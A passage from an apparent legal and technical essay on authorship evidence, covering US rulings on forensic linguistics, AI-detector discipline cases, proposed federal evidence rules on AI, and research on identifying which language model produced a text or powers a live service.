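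This compromise keeps an untested conclusion from the jury, but it leaves jurors with the hardest judgment, which is how strongly a set of shared habits points to one writer. They have only the expert's experience as a guide to how rare those habits are. The compromise would work even less well for model attribution. Jurors can see "eat your cake and have it too" in two documents and weigh the match themselves, but they can't do the same with a small difference between two models' distributions of one-word answers. If a judge admitted that comparison and barred the expert's conclusion, jurors would have almost nothing to use.

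Selznick counts eleven reported decisions since then, but the breakdown of eight on authorship and two on identifying speakers adds up to only ten. The notes do list eleven cases, nine of them on authorship, including *Dutcher v. Bold Films*, which is missing from the list of authorship cases. Adding *Clifford* and *Van Wyk* to these nine gives eleven reported authorship decisions in forty years.

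Two of the nine cases contain little about linguistics, unlike the other seven. In *Martin v. Cruz* (2010), a California court rejected a linguist's declaration that came with a late motion. In *United States v. Causey* (2022), a military court excluded testimony that an undercover agent's messages did not read like a 13-year-old's, because the issue was what the defendant had believed.

| Case | Court | What the linguist could put forward |
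|---|---|---|
| *New Jersey v. McGuire* (2011) | New Jersey | Comparisons, from experts on both sides |
| *Fahlman v. Lagomarsino* (2012) | California | Opinion that a dead man had not written a letter |
| *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg* (2013) | Federal | Written declaration, considered by a magistrate without a jury |
| *People v. Coleman* (2014) | Illinois | Similarities only, with a rebuttal expert on differences |
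| *Dutcher v. Bold Films* (2019) | Federal | Testimony without restrictions |
| *In re Masters* (2019) | California | Opinion that a prisoner probably had not written incriminating documents |
| *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020) | Federal | Opinion that questioned and known documents probably shared an author |

The two Californian rulings let a linguist exclude someone as the author of a text. Exclusion may require only a few clear mismatches, and the expert doesn't have to show that nobody else writes the same way, so it can seem safer than identifying the author. But mismatches can also come from a change of genre, an editor or a deliberate disguise. In *McGuire*, the prosecution alleged that the defendant had tried to frame the victim's sister by writing an anonymous note that blamed her for the murder.

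*Kleiman* went furthest in discussing and allowing an opinion on authorship, but the surveys disagree about what the court allowed. Selznick reads the case as allowing an opinion on common authorship, and cites Dundon for the contrary view that the linguist could speak only about similarities and differences. Dundon's *A Shifting Precipice of Unsettled Law* set out to trace every American case on forensic stylistics. If Dundon is right, very little federal authority supports letting a jury hear a linguist's conclusion, because the court in *Dutcher* discussed the question only briefly.

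These cases don't show how often judges admit linguists' testimony. Lawrence Solan and Peter Tiersma, who study language and law, have pointed out that published opinions are "just the tip of the iceberg", since unchallenged testimony usually produces no ruling. Chaski has described three hearings after which judges let her testify, and none of them is among Selznick's eleven cases.

### Does an expert need a unique fingerprint?

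Linguists testify in court even though no one has proved that idiolects are unique. Selznick compares authorship evidence with blood types. About forty million people have the rarest type, AB-negative, so it cannot identify anyone by itself. But if other evidence has narrowed the suspects to three, and only one of them has the type found at the scene, the match is strong evidence against that person. In a world population of eight billion, about one person in 200 has the type, so a match is about 200 times as likely if the blood is the suspect's as if it came from a randomly chosen person. This is a likelihood ratio of about 200.

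The same reasoning would help an expert who only had to choose between two known models. The expert could admit that a third model might behave identically and still give the jury useful evidence, if other facts ruled that model out. Access records or contracts might do that, although a seller that can download open-weight models could have used many models that don't appear in its contracts.

Voiceprints, which are graphs of a voice's acoustic properties, show the risk of relying too heavily on the premise that each voice is unique. Some courts admitted them in the 1960s and 1970s and others refused. Acceptance declined substantially after *Daubert*. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal court in Texas found that the analysis could not reliably separate variation in one person's voice from differences between people. Error rates also varied widely with the recording conditions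 and the examiner's skill, and attempts to disguise the voice affected the results.

An expert on model fingerprints would face a similar problem. Sampling, quantization and system prompts all make one checkpoint's outputs vary, and the expert would have to show that outputs from different checkpoints differ by more than that. If the expert tested only clean outputs under a single configuration, opposing counsel could raise the same objection that led the court to exclude the voiceprint evidence in *Angleton*.

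### Science or skilled judgment

*Kumho Tire* requires judges to check every expert but leaves open which questions they should ask a linguist. Selznick would apply the *Daubert* factors to computational methods, because researchers can repeat them and measure their accuracy, and would treat forensic stylistics as "other specialized knowledge", like the work of a fraud examiner who recognises common signs of fraud. Selznick reasons that stylistics is not yet a science, since linguists apply it differently and have not agreed on reliable markers of authorship. Some practitioners disagree. Robert Leonard argues that linguists, like other scientists, build competing hypotheses and test which of them best explains the patterns in the data.

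Chaski objects that with stylistics "it is always possible to find an alternative analysis and opposing conclusion". The spelling in the Lindbergh ransom note, for example, suggests a German speaker. However, the writer spelled "public", "indication" and "signature" correctly while getting "where" and "ready" wrong, and one sentence follows English word order where German would differ. A linguist could therefore argue that a fluent English speaker had planted the errors. Selznick accepts that, with only this note, each side might have found a linguist to support it.

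Solan has partly defended the intuitive experts, saying they are "not provably less reliable" than those who use algorithms. But Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show reliability, so a lack of evidence that untested experts are either more or less reliable should count against that party. This favours Ainsworth and Juola's view that courts should prefer tested methods.

Selznick proposes that judges ask about a stylistic expert's training, care and treatment of alternative explanations, and whether studies show that such experts do better than laypeople. Selznick found no studies comparing stylistic linguists with laypeople at attributing texts, and relies instead on judges who have said that the testimony can help a jury. Selznick's answer to whether the field reaches reliable results also rests largely on courts having admitted the testimony. These rulings help predict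 later ones, but they are not evidence that the linguists were right.

Treating stylistics as a skill also gives experts less reason to publish error rates. A computational expert who publishes a 12% error rate gives the other side something to attack, while a stylistic expert who publishes none may face only questions about experience. Computational experts still have to explain their choices of which features to count and which algorithm to use, and Selznick agrees with critics who want those choices open to the opposing expert instead of hidden in a "black box".

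Selznick found that some courts apply the *Daubert* factors to linguists and others don't, regardless of the type of linguistics. In *Restivo v. Hessemann* (2017), a federal appeals court held that a scientist whose opinion falls short of scientific certainty may give it as specialized knowledge if it shows the rigour normal in the field. An AI researcher who recognises a model's habits from long use could try to testify on that basis, but would have to explain how that experience led to the conclusion and why it was enough. This would be hard to do for a model released a month earlier.

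### English practice

*On Admissible Linguistic Evidence* (Coulthard, 2013) describes an English case about who wrote an email sent from the account of an executive at a software company. The writer knew about a phone call made less than two hours earlier, so only three executives, and possibly their assistant, could have written it. The account name did not establish the author, because the assistant could send messages from the executive's account on her own computer. English courts in 2013 had less demanding criteria for evidence than *Daubert*, particularly on error rates, though Coulthard expected them to adopt similar criteria before long.

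The lawyers wanted Coulthard to say how likely it was that a particular person had written the email. He declined, and argues that such a statement amounts to an opinion on guilt, which only a judge or jury with all the evidence can form. Instead, he first drops any candidate whose known writing is incompatible with the language of the questioned text. For the rest, he rates how distinctive the shared language choices are on a five-point scale, from "not distinctive" to "exceptionally distinctive".

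His two steps correspond roughly to the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Compatibility concerns how probable the wording is if the candidate wrote it, and distinctiveness concerns how probable it is if someone else did. He rightly leaves the prior odds to the court. But he doesn't quantify "exceptionally distinctive", so two experts could use the phrase for evidence of very different strength.

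Coulthard used Google to show how quickly combinations of ordinary words become rare. The word "disgruntled" had about 12.8 million hits, "disgruntled current former employees" had 55, and adding "or unsuccessful" reduced the count to zero. This shows that the email's wording was unique, but so is a long enough phrase from almost any text. The evidence about authorship came from another executive's emails, which contained most of the same distinctive vocabulary. Those emails concerned the same troubles with the press, so some of the overlap probably came from the subject. Coulthard recognises that topic affects vocabulary, and therefore gives more weight to shared combinations of words than to single words.

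The first jury could not reach a verdict. Most of the American evidence specialists who discussed the analysis with Coulthard at a 2012 workshop thought a US court would admit it.

### AI detectors and student discipline

Universities have faced the question of machine authorship more often than criminal courts, because teachers run essays through AI detectors, which estimate how much of a text a machine wrote. In autumn 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay on Christianity and Islam. Turnitin's detector gave the essay a score of 100%, according to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*. Newby denied using AI, but the university found a violation and rejected his appeal.

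Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions of this kind. Judges normally defer to colleges in such cases. An appellate opinion from New York Courts limits them to asking whether the college substantially followed its own rules and whether its decision was arbitrary or made in bad faith. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn schools' decisions on academic integrity. It suggests that this case was different because the parties disputed what had happened, not what counts as a violation.

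Justice Randy Sue Marber ruled for Newby on 28 January 2026, calling the finding against him and the denial of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason" (quoted in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student*, 2026). According to *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student Accused of AI*, by the law firm LCW, the court held that Adelphi's actions had no rational basis and that the university had not substantially complied with its own procedures. Adelphi had to clear Newby's record and withdraw the penalty. LCW recommends that someone who took no part in the original decision hear the appeal.

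The court reviewed Adelphi's decision and did not find that AI detectors are inadmissible or inaccurate. An Article 78 court can rule for the student without holding a *Frye* hearing on the software or measuring its error rate. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and ten years of full-time teaching. Even if Turnitin were as good as Adelphi claimed, the university could have lost for breaking its own rules. The court's finding that the decision had no rational basis suggests that a perfect score and a teacher's judgment are not always enough to justify a university's decision.

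A score of 100% means that the software classed the whole essay as machine-written, not that there was a 100% chance that a machine wrote it. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays, a university that checked 10,000 of them would accuse about 100 innocent students. The score also does not identify which model, if any, wrote the essay.

Schools are in a stronger position when they have evidence besides a detector's score. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused a preliminary injunction to the parents of a Hingham High School student punished for using AI on a history project. Teachers there had a detector's flag, but they also had the document's revision history and citations to books that did not exist, which are much harder for a student to explain away.

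### Machine evidence without an expert

A party might also offer a detector's score, or a program's attribution to a particular model, without calling an expert. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when the only witness ran the program but doesn't know how it works. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence whenever the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony.

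Baker Botts counted more than 70 written comments on the proposal. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In US Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. These accounts can both be right, because facial recognition and similar tools are AI but not generative AI.

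On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee declined to advance the rule. It redrafted the text to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

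The committee's draft note has no legal force, but it is the most detailed official guide to what a court might require of a model-attribution program. Under the note, a judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps, and whether others could reproduce or audit its output. The judge would also consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system and whether the opposing party had enough information to challenge it. A company that sold attributions but kept its reference samples secret would have trouble meeting several of these criteria. So would an investigator who tested an alias like "chat-latest" and saved nothing, since the provider may have replaced the checkpoint behind it before anyone could repeat the test.

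The committee would usually reject a process nobody can explain. But it would let a party overcome that objection if an expert described how the system was trained and presented studies showing that it seldom errs. That would leave room for neural methods, which can be accurate without giving reasons a person could follow.

### Faked outputs

A transcript of an AI model's output is also very easy to fake. The committee has drafted another rule, 901(c), for evidence that one side calls a deepfake, a fabrication made with generative AI and passed off as genuine. The draft covers text as well as images and recordings. A party who challenged a transcript would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The side offering the transcript would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally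 sets.

The first step is meant to stop parties from casting doubt on everything merely because fakes exist. Judges already have some power to prevent this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

The committee has held this draft back too, because courts have seen few such disputes. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed, under 2%, had faced a deepfake challenge. The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged.

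The judiciary opened a new round of public comment on 14 August 2026, and US Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists evidence rules 104 and 902 but not 707. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed either AI rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. A revived rule would still need another round of comment, then approval by the judiciary's governing bodies and the Supreme Court, and would then take effect unless Congress blocked or changed it. For now, the rules don't clearly require a party who offers a program's conclusion without an expert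 to prove that the program is reliable.

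## Identifying the source model from finished text

If the provider embedded no watermark, an investigator with only a finished essay or program can still compare it with text from candidate models. The investigator sends the same prompts to every candidate and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, learns from these answers which features are typical of each model. It then scores the questioned text for each candidate, and the investigator picks the model with the highest score.

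Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 had written an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They started with a neural network that turns passages into lists of numbers and trained it further for this task. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% by guessing. A much simpler classifier, which only counted words and pairs of words, reached 85.5%.

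The held-back answers came from the same collection of prompts as the training answers, an advantage that would be missing in a real case. But the advantage seems small. With four small open-weight models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 92.4% when Sun and colleagues trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another, drawn from real users' conversations.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, reached a lower accuracy, 81.4%, with one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Guessing would give 12.5%. Their test also had more candidates, a simpler classifier and only 799 prompts, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that newer models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising until they had about 10,000 training answers.

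### Why models write differently

Models' answers differ mostly in their choice of words. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, a classifier still identified which of five models had written it 88.9% of the time. Shuffling the letters cut that to 39.1%. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". Layout also helps identify the model. Accuracy was 73.1% when the researchers replaced all the text with a placeholder and left only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists.

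*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) reports slight differences in how often models use certain words and grammatical categories, the kinds of features that stylometrists count in human writing. Models in the same family often use these features at similar rates, as do the versions of Llama with 13 billion and 65 billion parameters.

Developers train their models on different text and then tune them on different example answers, and the tuning can greatly affect how easy the models' outputs are to tell apart. Sun and colleagues took untuned versions of Llama and Gemma and trained both on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling the two models' outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier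 could then tell the copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. A text with patterns typical of GPT-4o may therefore come from another model trained on GPT-4o's output.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could distinguish models from their text even when the models were trained on exactly the same data. A difference in model size, training settings or random seed (the starting number for the random choices in training) was enough.

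The temperature setting matters much less. A classifier given one model's answers at five temperatures picked the right temperature 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Not knowing the temperature therefore probably makes it only slightly harder for an investigator to identify the model.

### When the true model is not a candidate

A classifier trained on five models can only output one of those five. Such classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with softmax, the formula language models use for token probabilities, so the candidates' probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose three candidates score 1, −4 and −5. The first gets a probability of 99%, even if it is a poor match, because the other two are worse. If the investigator then adds the true model and it scores 4, the first candidate's probability drops to 5%.

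Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of training and then tested the classifier on that model's answers. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. With ChatGPT left out, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, an open-weight model trained partly on synthetic text. In a dispute, collecting more texts would not have corrected errors like these, because most of the new texts would also have been attributed to the wrong developer.

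Classifiers usually handle text from models missing from their training data by naming no model when their confidence falls below a threshold. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Wrote the Book?* with GhostWriteBench, a collection of books they generated with ten models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. The books average about 49,000 words. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong and missed attributions. With 10 to 35 training books per model, four existing methods scored 0.94 to 0.96 on new books by the same models. When the true model was missing from training, so that the right answer was to name none, the same methods scored 0.28 to 0.49, even though they had whole books to work with, which is far more text than most investigators will have.

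Shetty and colleagues designed a method called TRACE to cope better with unknown models. It runs the book through GPT-2, a small and old language model, and calculates at each point how widely GPT-2 spreads its probability over the possible next tokens v:

e = −Σ_v P(v | text so far) log P(v | text so far).

This quantity, the entropy, is near 0 where one next token is almost certain and higher where many are plausible. TRACE pairs each value with the one after it and builds a 50-by-50 map of how common each pairing is. It then finds the known book with the most similar map, but names no model if even that map is too different.

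One version of TRACE scored 0.58 when the true model was missing, the best result of any method, and 0.91 when it was present. Another version scored 0.96 when the model was present but only 0.37 when it was missing. The 0.58 score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across three random divisions of the books. TRACE rejected every book by a human author, but those books came from Project Gutenberg, whose works are mostly old enough to be out of copyright, so they were probably easy to tell from a modern model's prose. Shetty and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to texts under 10,000 tokens, so nearly all letters, essays and emails are too short for it.

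*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 928 books by five models in six languages. No method was best in every setting, and performance generally fell when the subject area, model or language differed from those of the training books.

### Attributing code

Programs must follow strict rules, but models still differ in how they name variables, lay out code and write comments, the explanatory notes that the computer ignores. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified, with 95.4% accuracy, which of five models had written a C program. It also distinguished GPT-4o from its close relative GPT-4.1 with 97.6% accuracy. Comments were an important clue. Removing them lowered the accuracy of another classifier they tested on the five models from 92.7% to 85.5%. In one example, GPT-4o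 added comments to a program that only prints a single message, while GPT-4.1 added none.

These figures may somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy. The 4,000 tasks came from only 300 templates, such as sorting a list of a given length, so the test could include near-copies of training tasks. The researchers also tried programs from entirely new templates, and the classifier attributed them to the right OpenAI model with 99% or 100% confidence, though that confidence doesn't measure how often the classifier is wrong.

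*Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for identifying which of four models (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Qwen) wrote a piece of code. The method tries to subtract whatever all the solutions to a problem have in common, leaving only the model's habits. On 228 programming problems kept out of training, accuracy across four programming languages averaged 92.7% for code without comments and 98.4% for code with them. In a check on Java, the subtraction added only half a percentage point. Solutions to easy problems were often harder to attribute than solutions to difficult ones, probably because easy problems have a standard solution that every model produces.

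When Guo and colleagues trained on C, Go and Java and tested on Python, accuracy was 93.5% with comments and 69.7% without them. This suggests that the way a model writes English comments stays similar across programming languages.

Neither study tested deliberate attempts to disguise the source model, and anyone can strip the comments from a program in seconds. Bisztray and colleagues cite earlier work on human programmers in which adversarial edits misled authorship classifiers in 99% of attempts. There is no obvious reason why classifiers that identify AI models would be harder to mislead.

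### Short, edited and paraphrased text

Prose rarely reaches an investigator exactly as the model produced it. The table gives the effect of several changes made by software.

| Change to the text | Study | Candidates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paraphrase | Sun and colleagues | 5 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| Summary | Sun and colleagues | 5 | 97.1% | 58.1% |
| Paraphrase of about a third of the sentences | Modarres and colleagues | 8 | 81.4% | 77.9% |
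| Full paraphrase | Modarres and colleagues | 8 | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| Full paraphrase, then removal of formatting, capitals, punctuation and the opening and closing words | Modarres and colleagues | 8 | 81.4% | 55.9% |

The 91.4% accuracy is probably too optimistic for real cases. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on paraphrased answers, so its training examples already reflected how paraphrasing changed each model's text. An investigator who doesn't know that someone paraphrased a text, or which program they used, has no such examples.

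None of these tests used human editors. Paraphrasing a third of the sentences lowered scores by less than four points, so light editing might leave most of the signal intact. But a person editing a model's answer may start by deleting the stock opening and the bold headings, which are among the best clues.

Mixed authorship appears to reduce accuracy more. Shetty and colleagues studied only books with a single author, but Modarres and colleagues included tasks in which the user supplies much of the content. Their classifier, choosing among eight models, was right 95.3% of the time for arguments and advice, but 35.9% for rewriting and 39.4% for combining sources. Many real disputes will resemble the rewriting task, since people often ask a model to tidy up their own drafts.

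Short texts also carry less information. For the five chat models, Sun and colleagues reached about 50% accuracy from the first token alone, and the gains levelled off after about 256 tokens. The first token helps because models tend to open their answers differently, but an editor can easily change an opening. After paraphrasing and stripping the text, Modarres and colleagues reached 22% to 27% accuracy from 50-word passages, compared with about half from the full response. The last 50 words were the most informative.

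Models from the same family are usually harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% by guessing. Modarres and colleagues distinguished Llama 3.1 from Llama 3.3 at the same size 66.4% of the time, against 50% by guessing. But they were right 99.6% of the time when distinguishing a Mistral model from a smaller one trained to imitate it, so related models don't always write alike. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on mathematics problems and applied the change at several strengths. The full change was easier to detect than a slight one, but versions at neighbouring strengths were almost impossible to tell apart. An expert can therefore usually identify a model's family with much more confidence than its exact checkpoint.

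Some methods are designed to resist these losses. *FDLLM* (2025) describes a detector trained on 90,000 samples from 20 models in two languages. It reports high accuracy even on unseen models, and much greater resistance than earlier methods to polishing, translation and synonym swaps. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the detector would work after a person cuts half the paragraphs and writes new ones.

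Knowing the prompt can also help. Modarres and colleagues took all eight models' answers to the same prompt, averaged their numerical representations and subtracted the average from each, which removed much of the prompt's influence. On the heavily altered text, this raised accuracy with that representation from 41.9% to 59.4%. An investigator who found the prompt on a suspect's laptop could give it to every candidate model and make the same correction.

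### The argument that attribution is impossible

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that attribution may also fail in principle. They treat a model as the set of texts it can produce. An investigator receives an endless stream of these texts that eventually includes every one, and names a candidate model after each text. Attribution succeeds if the investigator eventually names the right model and never changes the answer after that. This test comes from E. M. Gold's 1967 work on learning languages from examples.

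Attribution succeeds when the list of candidate models is finite and the models differ in what they can produce, because for each candidate some finite set of texts rules out every candidate with a narrower range of outputs. It can fail when the list is infinite. Suppose one model can write the letter x any number of times, and the others can write it at most once, at most twice, and so on. If the longest text so far has 40 letters, it could have come from the unlimited model or from the one that stops at 40, and a longer text would leave the same doubt at its own length. Cebrian and colleagues think fine-tuning creates a similar situation, since anyone can narrow an open-weight model to a chosen set of outputs.

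Their new result is that no procedure can guarantee the right answer in Gold's test, even with only two candidate models. In their example, both models can write x any number of times, but the first writes an even number half the time and the second only a sixth of the time. The test lets an adversary choose the order of the texts, so the adversary can hide these frequencies by presenting x, xx, xxx and so on, regardless of which model is running.

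If the outputs are sampled at random instead, the same two models are easy to separate. Each even-length text is three times as probable under the first model as under the second, and each odd-length text is 0.6 times as probable. Twenty texts from the first model would typically include about ten of each, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 357 in favor of the first model. Cebrian and colleagues accept that random samples could reveal the difference over time, so their claim that attribution is provably impossible in realistic settings is too strong.

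It is realistic to assume that most language models can be made to write almost anything, so an investigator can seldom rule one out just because a certain text exists. The assumption that texts arrive in an adversarial order is realistic only for some users. It fits a propagandist who generates a thousand posts and publishes the twenty least typical ones, which distorts the frequencies that a classifier relies on, but it doesn't fit a student who hands in the first answer.

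Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how many candidates there could be. With C closed models, O open ones and D datasets, and with each open model fine-tuned on at most one dataset, the number of possible variants is

N = C + O(1 + D).

The number of possible model variants had passed 30,000 by 2025 and had been doubling about every six months. As far as anyone knows, nobody has made most of them, but an investigator can't list those that exist, so a classifier needs to be able to reject every candidate.

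Computing power is a smaller obstacle than they suggest, at least for a single case. By their optimistic estimate, the Frontier supercomputer could calculate the probability of a 100,000-token text under every known model in about 1.3 seconds. Checking a year of American AI output would take it about 200 years, but a court wouldn't need to do that. Access to the weights is harder to get, because the developers of closed models don't release them.

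### Compared with human authors

An investigator can ask a model for 10,000 texts of whatever kind, length and language the case involves, while a linguist can seldom get more of a human suspect's writing in the right genre. This makes it practical to measure the error rate under the conditions of the case, as Grant recommends for human authorship. Fewer samples may be enough, since Bisztray and colleagues found that about 2,000 programs per model would have worked nearly as well as the full 4,000.

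The list of candidate models is much less stable than a list of human suspects, because new models appear every month and providers replace old ones. If a text came from a name that the provider reassigns to newer checkpoints, such as "chat-latest", an investigator who starts a few weeks later may no longer be able to collect reference text from the right checkpoint. This is less of a problem for open-weight models, because anyone who kept a copy of the weights can generate more text years later.

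## Identifying a live model from its answers to set questions

An investigator who can still query a service can choose questions that the candidate models would answer differently. The simplest question is what the model is called, but the answer is poor evidence.

### Why models get their own names wrong

A model can give its name reliably only if its developer trained it to or if the system prompt supplies it. Otherwise it gives a likely answer based on its training text, which may include many conversations with other chatbots. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that SOLAR-10.7B called itself GPT-3 and that Google's Gemma 7B called itself LaMDA, an older Google model. The paper attributes most such errors to developers training models on other models' output. Models that identified themselves correctly usually named only their model family. A provider can also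 change the answer by putting a different name in the system prompt.

Many current models still make this mistake. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a 2026 survey of 190 models, used short questions in eight languages and no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but wrong names made up about 8% of all replies. The median model gave one less than 1% of the time. A name counted as wrong only if it didn't match the model's family, so these figures don't show how often models name their exact version correctly. Errors also varied with the language of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

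A model giving the wrong name for itself can suggest that its developer copied another company's model, but it doesn't prove it. When three versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude, which fits the common explanation that Moonshot trained them on Claude's output. But Claude models have also called themselves Qwen and DeepSeek. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves. It attributed this to hallucination and ruled out copying because the seven models' outputs differed enough from those of other models. That difference is good evidence that the seven were not other models under new names, but weaker evidence about whether their training data included other models' answers.

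A model's habit of giving the wrong name can also disappear with the next release. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid questions about identity inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus directly claimed a false identity in 74% of conversations, but its successor, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 14%. Such a habit can still help an investigator who has already recorded it. Pasquini and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, whereas the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi, so the false answer helped to distinguish the two.

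### Eight crafted questions

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, which uses questions whose answers differ greatly between models but stay similar when one model runs under different system prompts and settings. They started with about 50 questions and used a search program to keep the eight that worked best together. One useful type asks when the developer last updated the model. The answer is often made up, but it tends to differ between versions. Harmful requests also work well, because models word their refusals differently and refuse under almost any system prompt.

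The classifier was trained on simulated applications built on 42 models. Each model answered the eight questions under 75 configurations, which varied the system prompt and temperature and sometimes added retrieved documents or an instruction to reason step by step. In tests with system prompts and templates that were not in its training data, the classifier identified the right model 95.3% of the time from all eight answers and about 90% of the time from three. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with close relatives such as a fine-tuned version from another company.

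A second version of LLMmap lets users add models without retraining the classifier. It converts a service's answers into a list of numbers and finds the closest match in a database. It was right 81% of the time for models that were in the database but had not been used in training. A further test, which detects models that are not in the database, was about 82% accurate.

The original 2024 tool doesn't carry over to new models. In 2026 Xi put its eight questions to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times each. The wording of the answers changed between rounds in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, and neither the refusals nor the names the models gave could distinguish the two versions. Xi had very few answers and no classifier trained on these models, so the result doesn't show that crafted questions have stopped working.

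### Comparing distributions of one-word answers

Providers can easily recognise crafted questions, so Bruckner used everyday ones. In ten tasks, Bruckner asked models for random or favourite numbers and colours, a letter, a word, an animal, a city or the result of a coin flip. Bruckner set each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 combinations. Most of the 165 models answered each combination 30 times at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones answered 15 times. The whole collection of about 326,000 answers cost $34.44.

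To compare two models on one cell, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two models' answer distributions and M is the average of the two, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a P(a) log₂ [P(a) / M(a)] + ½ Σ_a Q(a) log₂ [Q(a) / M(a)].

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. Suppose one model always picks 42 and another picks 42 half the time and 37 the other half. M then gives 42 a probability of 75% and 37 a probability of 25%, and the divergence is about 0.31. Averaging the divergence over the cells gives an overall distance between the models.

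The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. When Bruckner used these distances for verification, the equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 cells. It was 23.3% with one cell, 10.6% with eight and 9.5% with 16, so most of the improvement comes from the first eight. An eight-cell check takes about 120 one-word answers, few enough for a deployer to repeat it every day.

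When two providers served the same model, the median distance rose to 0.227. Bruckner's measure ranked a true claim as closer than a false one about 97% of the time when the reference came through the same mix of providers, but 88% when it came from another provider. The 88% figure is a better guide for an auditor who checks a reseller against the developer's own service.

Bruckner also left out models whose hidden reasoning users can't switch off, because answers given after a long chain of reasoning may be distributed differently from immediate ones. The published error rates therefore don't cover those models.

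### Forty questions

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, includes reasoning models at their default settings and tries to name the exact model. The 96 questions nearly all have the form "Name a color. Reply with one word only." Parikh put them to 94 models, usually eight times each, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. These counts are the model's profile. When a service gives answer a to a question, each candidate's score goes up by

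log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)],

where n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer in its profile, N is the number of answers to that question in its profile, and V is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. The candidate with the highest total wins.

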